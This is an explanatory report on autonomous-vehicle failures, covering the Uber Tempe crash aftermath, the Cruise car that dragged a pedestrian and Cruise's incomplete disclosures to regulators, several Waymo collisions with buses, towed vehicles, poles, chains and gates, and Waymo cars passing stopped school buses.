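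The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also considered Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the automated driving system in control. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, even though its occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

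NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB did not name the software in the probable cause but addressed it in separate findings, which faulted Uber for failing to manage the risks of a system with known limitations.

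Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (newmobility.news, 2023) reports that a conviction on that charge could have brought eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

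### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two staff on board and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The new software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the ADS to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The company also resolved the incompatibility with Volvo's factory system, which could now stay on, by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing on braking priorities with Volvo.

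Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that the software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, a claim that Fortune (2019) repeated. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other situations, because Uber's engineers already knew this case in detail when they changed it. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

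Uber expected to need until about 2024 to put a full safety management system in place. But it gave up its self-driving programme and sold the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, a driverless-truck developer, in a deal announced in December 2020.

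## The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan Sentra struck a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) to pull over, dragging her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

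Far more is public about this crash than about the Cruise car that drove into wet concrete seven weeks earlier. Cruise (2024) released a report that it and its majority owner, General Motors, had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a technical annex, partly redacted as confidential, the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and disputed several of their conclusions.

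### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The table follows Exponent's timeline. The first two speeds are Koopman's readings from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
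| −4.7 | 15 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic in her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her; its left front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
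| +1.83 | – | The car moves off to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | – | The ADS registers a problem with the wheels and begins another stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which never consistently classified what it had detected, Cruise's software initially classified the woman correctly. It identified her as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact and tracked her across the car's lane. It also tracked the Nissan, and by 4.8 seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the ADS only checked whether either path would conflict with the car's route. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, or for where she might end up if it did.

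Exponent calculated that, to avoid touching her, the ADS would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, when the car was 6.55 metres from the point of impact. No ADS can respond instantly, so a car that waited until she was in its lane would probably still have hit her, though perhaps at a lower speed. The Cruise car started braking about half a second after she landed and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

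Reacting to the first collision would have given the car another 2.1 seconds. From the logged speeds, it was then about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, travelling at 17.6 mph, or 7.87 metres per second. Suppose the software and brakes took half a second to respond, and the car then braked at a fairly mild 2 m/s². It would have stopped in

7.87 × 0.5 + 7.87² / (2 × 2) ≈ 19.4 metres.

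Exponent concluded that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the first collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds. Exponent did find that the ADS contributed to the impact by failing to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter the lane.

Exponent also compared the car with a human driver. It assumed that a person takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. This fairly answers whether the car did worse than a person, but a computer doesn't need 2 seconds to detect a collision in the next lane. Koopman objects that the annex keeps changing its standard, accepting the car's acceleration towards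 a pedestrian based on a high-confidence machine prediction, then excusing the late braking because a human could not have done better.

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane. Its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The rule requires drivers to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so it is not certain that the car broke it. Police found the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian. But if the Cruise car had held back until she was clear of its lane, it would probably have been well behind the Nissan when the Nissan struck her.

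### Why it moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision either by making an emergency stop and staying there or by pulling over to the edge of the road, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact was. Pulling over makes sense after another vehicle has scraped the side of the car, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can block the road or cause a second crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for obstructing traffic may have encouraged this design, though he offers no direct evidence.

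The software made the car pull over because it classed a frontal impact as a side impact. It worked out where the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before contact, but the tracking had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman. The software last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked only because the software detected something in the space ahead. She was lying face down close to the bumper, where the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

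Exponent concluded that failing to classify her as a pedestrian did not cause the second movement. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as if it might be a person. The software's crucial error was misjudging her position. The rule itself also had a weakness, because it allowed the car to move off by itself after hitting what might be a person if the impact appeared to be on the side.

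A map error contributed to the dragging. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to end a pullover, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. If the software had located the impact correctly, or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second when it pulled forward. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on its left side as it moved. The automated driving system (ADS) briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, and a mismatch between the wheels' rotation eventually triggered the final stop. The ADS had registered a problem with the car's ability to drive, but not the person underneath it. If it had not registered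 that problem, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop.

Remote assistance came too late to prevent this. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one of them said "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman recommends that a car wait for a remote assistant before moving after any collision it has detected. The usual downside would be a lane blocked for a little longer. Exponent said an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

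Misjudging the impact was an interpretation failure, which became a recovery failure when the car pulled over. The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the software had no reliable information about the pedestrian.

### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of its driverless system. The remedy was an update to the collision-detection software, and Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and said it would install the update in the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

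The update addressed the last part of the sequence. Cruise's filing describes no change to how the ADS predicted collisions between other road users or tracked a person who had just been hit. There is also no public record of how well the update worked in driverless service, because Cruise never resumed driverless passenger rides.

On 3 October, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet while engineers worked on a fix. Three weeks later, Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Even without the expansion Cruise had been planning, 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover about 35 million miles a year. At the estimated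 rates, they would have about one such collision every three years at the low end and three or four a year at the high end.

### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

One contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3.45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had this information before the company briefed officials later that day.

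Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video from nine cameras and answer their questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself".

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Whether Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Part of the video, with connection problems; a full copy followed within three hours | No |
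| California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff at the meeting recalled the full video, but the DMV said that the footage ended at the first stop | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times and without problems | Yes, when they asked |
| CPUC | Nothing; Cruise's employee said he had offered the video, and the CPUC analyst denied it | No |
| News media | A clip that ended around the moment of impact | No |

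The video could reveal what had happened if people saw it clearly. At the meeting with the city's transport, police and fire officials, one official asked whether it showed the car driving on with the woman trapped under it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it did. But they did not raise the subject themselves at any of the other meetings, even though the deputy general counsel had called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing to meet NHTSA. Two Cruise employees later told Quinn Emanuel they had heard second-hand that a colleague had expressed relief that the DMV had not asked about it.

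Cruise also left the pullover and the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, due within a day, although the agency required a description of events before, during and after the crash. In the follow-up report, due within ten days, Cruise told the agency there were no updates. A paralegal drafted both reports, but a senior lawyer and the communications director were responsible for approving the first. Cruise added the pullover and the dragging to its 30-day report in November, after General Motors urged it to.

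Cruise's statements to the press are harder to explain as an oversight. Early news stories had left out the Nissan, and executives were eager to correct them. Cruise told reporters that its car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Its communications staff kept saying this after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the public account.

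Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA on the same day, which is good evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging from that agency. The firm's conclusion is limited because its clients were Cruise and General Motors, it interviewed no regulators, and a forensic check could not determine which video the DMV had seen.

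### The suspension, the penalties and the end of the service

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. The agency said it had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover had hindered the agency's oversight. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman also argues that the poor disclosure was probably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

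Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up and had offered to pay the CPUC $75,000. The two settled for $112,500 in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, under an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient view of the company's intentions.

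Cruise received all three penalties for its reporting of the crash rather than its car's driving. The crash would have led to a recall even if the company had been candid, and the DMV's first reason suggests that it might also have led to a suspension. Prompt disclosure would have removed the DMV's second reason and might have shortened the interruption, but there is no way to know by how much.

General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The company might have made the same decision for these commercial reasons even without the crash. But by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months without a driverless passenger service, while Waymo, which had received the same permission to expand in San Francisco in August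 2023, had kept operating.

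## Collisions with a towed pickup, a bendy bus, a pole, chains and gates

Between December 2022 and December 2024, driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo ran into a city bus, a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and several chains and gates. Waymo reported no injuries in its collisions. The collisions are puzzling because a person could easily have seen the obstacles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter to Waymo, describes several of the company's collisions as involving "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The cars had also detected the bus, the pickup and the pole, but their software misjudged how the two vehicles would move or the effect of hitting the pole.

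### The bus that bent in the middle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated or "bendy" bus, which has front and rear sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco at about 10 mph.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes the collision with the bus. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the ADS detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid its front section. The bus then slowed down. The ADS wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward in traffic and that the rear section would move with it. The car braked too late to avoid the bus.

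According to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023), Cruise's chief executive explained that the software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front. This is usually sensible, because the front of a bus shows where the rear will go. But the joint lets the bus bend but not stretch, so the front can't keep going while the rear slows down. The rear section was in plain view, and the software should have used its falling speed to correct the estimate for the front.

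If the bus braked gently, at 1.5 m/s², while the software predicted a steady speed, the bus would be ½ × 1.5 × *t*² metres short of its predicted position after *t* seconds. That is 3 metres after two seconds and almost 7 metres after three, enough to use up a short following distance in city traffic. Cruise's software kept using an old estimate after newer evidence had contradicted it, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions too readily.

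Cruise traced the fault to a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. Another update removed it two days afterwards. The company described the fault as affecting articulated vehicles, so the fix presumably covered lorries with trailers as well as buses. Cruise said that the same scenario would not recur, but its driverless service ended seven months after the collision, which left little time to test that claim on the road.

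Cruise had also recalled 80 cars in 2022, after a crash that injured two people. NHTSA said the software could "incorrectly predict" the path of an oncoming vehicle. Fixing that problem did not prevent a different prediction error later.

### The pickup that two Waymo cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the centre turn lane, which traffic in both directions shares for turning left. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still across both lanes.

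Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move. The pickup faced backwards, so its front axle was at the rear. This axle had "a significant steer angle", meaning its wheels were turned to one side.

An ordinary trailer soon swings into line behind a truck that is driving straight. If its wheels are a distance *L* behind the hitch and it starts at a small angle *θ*₀, its angle after the truck has travelled a distance *s* is roughly

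*θ*₀ × e^(−*s*/*L*).

If *L* is 5 metres, an angle of 20 degrees shrinks to about 1 degree over 15 metres, which takes less than two seconds at 20 mph.

If the pickup's wheels are turned, its body settles at an angle to the road, because its position is steady only when the wheels point along the road. If the wheels stay turned by 20 degrees, the body stays at 20 degrees too, however far the truck drives. With the same 5 metres, the trailing wheels would run 5 × sin 20° ≈ 1.7 metres to the side of the tow truck's centre line. If the pickup were 2 metres wide and the truck were in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, nearly a metre of the pickup would stick out into the next lane. These measurements are invented, but they fit the arrangement that Waymo described.

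Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), but did not publish the path its software had predicted. If the software treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer, it would have kept predicting that the pickup was about to swing out of the way. It could instead have wrongly expected the pickup to drive towards the car if it treated the pickup as a separate vehicle, since a pickup facing the car normally would. In either case, a few seconds of tracking would have shown that the pickup was holding its angle, and the car could have slowed down until its predictions matched the pickup's actual movement.

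The second collision illustrates a risk of running the same software in every car. Two Waymo cars that meet the same towed pickup may well make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgement does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Evidently, no warning after the first collision kept the second car clear of the pickup.

Neither car was carrying riders. Waymo told the police about the collisions that day and NHTSA four days later. It updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January. A week after the recall, which was Waymo's first, California suspended the company's planned expansion to Los Angeles and Sunnyvale for up to 120 days, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). The county official quoted in the article was concerned about obstruction of firefighters and police, not about the pickup.

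Waymo called the combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare". Its cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, and this was the only such encounter it reported. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in the second half of 2025. At that pace, an event that occurs once every 10 million miles would happen about every five weeks.

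The recall covered towed vehicles that do not follow in line, but towed loads can cause other errors in an ADS. NHTSA's May 2024 letter cites a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix on 13 May, four months after the pickup fix had reached the whole fleet. In June, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how the system handled objects that are normally stationary but that it detects as moving, such as those on a trailer. Software that has learned that trees stay still may mispredict a towed tree's movement even if the tree follows in line.

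### The pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a stationary object, a wooden utility pole, at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Traffic Technology Today reported that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger and that the pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could occur only if all of these conditions were true:

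- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the ADS would react to and avoid.

Waymo did not define "damage score" in the recall report, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. An ADS needs some such estimate because it should not brake for a drifting plastic bag as it would for a wall. One simple way to use the estimate would be to give each path a cost of

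*p* × *D* + *c*,

where *p* is the probability of hitting the object, *D* is the damage score and *c* covers everything else, such as delay or an awkward stopping place. Suppose the path to a convenient stopping place runs through the pole, so that *p* is 1, and has other costs of 1. A clear path to a worse place costs 3. With a damage score of 100, the convenient path costs 101 and the car takes the clear one. With a score of 1, the convenient path costs only 2, and the car drives into the pole. The numbers and formula are invented, but they show how a car can detect a pole, plan its path correctly by its own scoring and still hit it.

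A hard road edge on the map would have kept the pullover away from the pole even with the wrong score. Koopman's *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) argues that there was no mapping error, because the whole alley was drivable apart from the occasional pole, and that the map change was only a workaround. Waymo's report implies that the map fell short of the company's own specification, which calls for a hard edge around such poles. But Koopman is right about the more serious weakness, because a car that has detected a pole should be able to avoid it without relying on a map. He also says that the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole. The recall report confirms only that the software detected an object and scored it too low.

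If the score was wrong, the collision was an interpretation failure, because the software did not recognise the pole as a serious hazard. From outside, though, it looks like a priority failure, as if the car had ranked pulling over above avoiding the pole.

The last condition may help explain why the fault stayed hidden. A rubbish bin beside the pole could have made the car steer clear, and engineers would have seen a normal manoeuvre. The recall covered software and maps going back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars may have passed many poles safely because they were avoiding other objects nearby.

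Waymo updated both the software and the map. The map update added hard edges around poles that Waymo knew about, so it can't help with a pole that goes up after the map is made. The software update was meant to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects anywhere.

### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole collision. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024) listed 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. Some of the cars had hit chains and gates.

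Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains or gates, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them, from 4 December 2022 to 25 April 2024, and Waymo supplied nine more, from 28 February to 11 December 2024. The company said it had identified the problem before the investigation and was already working on updates. It completed that work with a release on 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during this rollout, and the report does not specify which software that car was running.

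Waymo said the possible causes were how the ADS detected the barrier and how it responded after detecting it. A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. If neighbouring lidar beams are separated by 0.1 degrees, they are about 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a chain one centimetre thick can hang between two of them. At 5 metres the gap is less than a centimetre. A car travelling at 8 mph needs only about 2 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², so even late detection should be enough in a parking lot if the software responds promptly. The software may not respond promptly if it filters out a few faint returns as noise.

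A gate is easier to detect, but the ADS also has to understand what it means. In its June 2024 letter, NHTSA counted chains and gates that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, like signs and signals. A car that looks for a way round a closed gate has failed to recognize that it should not enter. The Cruise car may have made the same mistake with the cones on Golden Gate Avenue.

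### Did the fixes hold?

All four recalls came after the company had updated every affected car.

| Obstacle | Cars or systems recalled | First collision cited | Update complete | Recall report filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 |
| Utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 |
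| Chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

The companies fixed the three narrowly defined faults within about a month. Waymo's update for chains and gates came two years after the first collision NHTSA cited, and Waymo said only that it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting them, without publishing a figure.

Waymo's cars have hit more chains since then. Companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* for a collision in Tempe in April 2025 describes a car turning into a parking-lot entrance at 2 mph and hitting a metal chain across it. Waymo reported five more collisions with chains, at up to 8 mph: one in Phoenix in April, one in Tempe in May, two in Los Angeles in June and one in Austin in September. In July, according to Waymo's report, a car in a Los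 Angeles parking lot stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it at 2 mph. The car had apparently detected the arm, so better detection alone would not have prevented that collision.

That makes at least seven collisions in the nine months after the update, compared with 16 in the previous two years. The monthly number hardly changed, while the number of cars covered by Waymo's recalls grew from 444 to 1,212 between February 2024 and May 2025. This is consistent with a lower rate per car, but the counts are not strictly comparable because NHTSA introduced new reporting thresholds in June 2025. Some minor contacts may also never be discovered. Waymo learned of the damaged chain in Phoenix more than two months after its car hit it.

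NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data, The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported. By then, Waymo's cars had hit at least five more chains, though NHTSA may not yet have received every report. The agency had collected 367 reports of all kinds, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

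Waymo's cars have also collided with moving barriers. In a report from Atlanta in April 2025, a car waited while a gate arm rose for the vehicle in front, then moved forward as the arm came down on it. In a Los Angeles report from June, an arm opened and closed again before the car got through, and the car drove into it. Waymo reported a similar collision in Scottsdale as recently as June 2026, when a car kept going as two arms began to lower. People know that a parking barrier may let through only one vehicle at a time, and an ADS must likewise be able to predict that an open barrier is about to close. Not all of these collisions point to a serious error. In Atlanta in November 2025, a car was creeping towards a closed gate when the gate swung out into it, which could easily happen to a human driver.

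Waymo's cars also hit other thin objects after the update. In April 2025, one hit a cord tied to a plastic chair in San Francisco, Waymo reported. More seriously, its cars struck fallen utility lines at 29 mph in Phoenix in August and at 25 mph in San Francisco in December. At 29 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 18 metres to stop, so detecting the line at 5 metres would be too late. The recall did not claim to cover fallen lines, which are not roadway barriers. But if the cars have difficulty detecting anything thin across the road, a remedy aimed at chains and gates addresses only part of the problem. Human drivers might miss a fallen line too, especially after dark.

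Making an ADS more cautious about chains could cause the opposite error, in which it stops for chains that don't block the way. Attack of the Fanboy reported in November 2026 on a video by Lou Pizzichillo, a pastor in Atlanta, whose Waymo stopped on its way out of a parking lot where chains hung from a height beam. Such chains usually warn drivers of tall vehicles, and an ordinary car can pass beneath them or brush through. The car began a three-point turn instead and got stuck sideways across the road. Pizzichillo's account is unverified, and nothing in it shows that the barrier update was responsible. To handle both kinds of chain, the software would have to distinguish those that block the way from those that only mark a height limit.

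## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

Waymo's cars hit most of the chains and gates at low speed, many of them in parking lots. In autumn 2025, the company faced a more serious complaint because its cars kept passing school buses that had stopped on public roads to let children on or off.

When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, swings out from the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a long bar at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. On an undivided road the rule applies in both directions, because a child may have to cross every lane. Unlike at an ordinary stop sign, drivers must wait even if the way looks clear,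 because the bus can hide a child who is about to step out.

### Why the cars stopped and then drove on

Waymo explained one cause to regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its automated driving system to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This makes sense when a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. But at some school bus stops, a Waymo car slowed or stopped correctly, and its software then determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

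The feature already existed, but it began to cause this behaviour only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software started to calculate that the car was blocking priority vehicles when it was only waiting for a school bus.

A simple model shows how a change in one part of the software can expose an old fault in another. Suppose the car moves off whenever

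*q* × *B* > *S*,

where *q* is the predicted probability that the car is in a priority vehicle's way, *B* is the penalty for blocking it and *S* is the penalty for leaving a school bus stop too early. Let *B* be 10 and *S* be 3. If the old software puts *q* at 0.1, the left side is 1 and the car stays. If the new software puts *q* at 0.5 in the same scene, the left side is 5 and the car goes. The numbers are invented, but in this model the penalties were wrong all along, and low values of *q* had kept the error from showing.

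To fix the problem, Waymo changed the ADS's priorities so that it no longer ranked clearing the way above staying put for a school bus with active signals. In the model, that means setting *S* higher than *B*. Since *q* can't exceed 1, no prediction could then make the car leave. This fix is more reliable than correcting the predictions alone, because another update might make them wrong again.

The car misjudged whether it was in the way (an interpretation failure), then let that judgement outweigh a rule it had already begun to follow (a priority failure). Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a loading bus won't move until it closes its door and turns off its signals, so the car has no reason to make room for it. Waymo's cars later had to weigh conflicting priorities at closed freeway work zones too.

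Waymo has not explained why its tests missed the problem. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still do worse in one kind of scene, and engineers who test the predictions separately may miss how the rest of the software uses them. Earlier road experience would not have helped either. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's ADS passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. Koopman argues that such totals are weak evidence of safety when the software keeps changing. This is right about school buses in September 2025, but it goes too far for the parts of the system that an update leaves alone.

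### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release that brings out the fault |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on with the stop arm still out |
| 25 September | Waymo receives the first of 12 citations that it later links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault while analysing a rise in cars passing school buses |
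| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a hotfix, a change made outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet in stages |
| 14 November | The last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

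The citation dates are those of the violations themselves. No collision resulted from any of them.

NHTSA acted on a media report of an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past the crossing control arm and near children who had just got off, and continued along the bus's left side past the stop arm. The first event in the recall report has the same date but a different description, so the two may be separate incidents.

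The Atlanta event also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to discover the violations there. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, as saying that its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. Staff found the violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses, so a district without such cameras might never have known about them.

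Koopman writes that Waymo reacted only when public pressure began. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the 22 September event, which partly contradicts him. But Waymo says only that its engineers discovered the fault in October, without giving the day, so it is unclear whether they found it before NHTSA stepped in. On 24 November, a week after the hotfix had reached every car, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in an email whether Waymo planned to file a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board made its decision eight days later.

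### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

In a letter dated 20 November 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). The recall report lists only 12 citations and does not give their locations. Even if all 12 were in Austin, Waymo had not linked at least seven of the district's 19 cases to the recalled fault.

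Part of the difference may come from the dates. The district's videos run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so they begin about a month before the faulty release was in wide use. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, an even earlier start, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo also said its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some had done so before.

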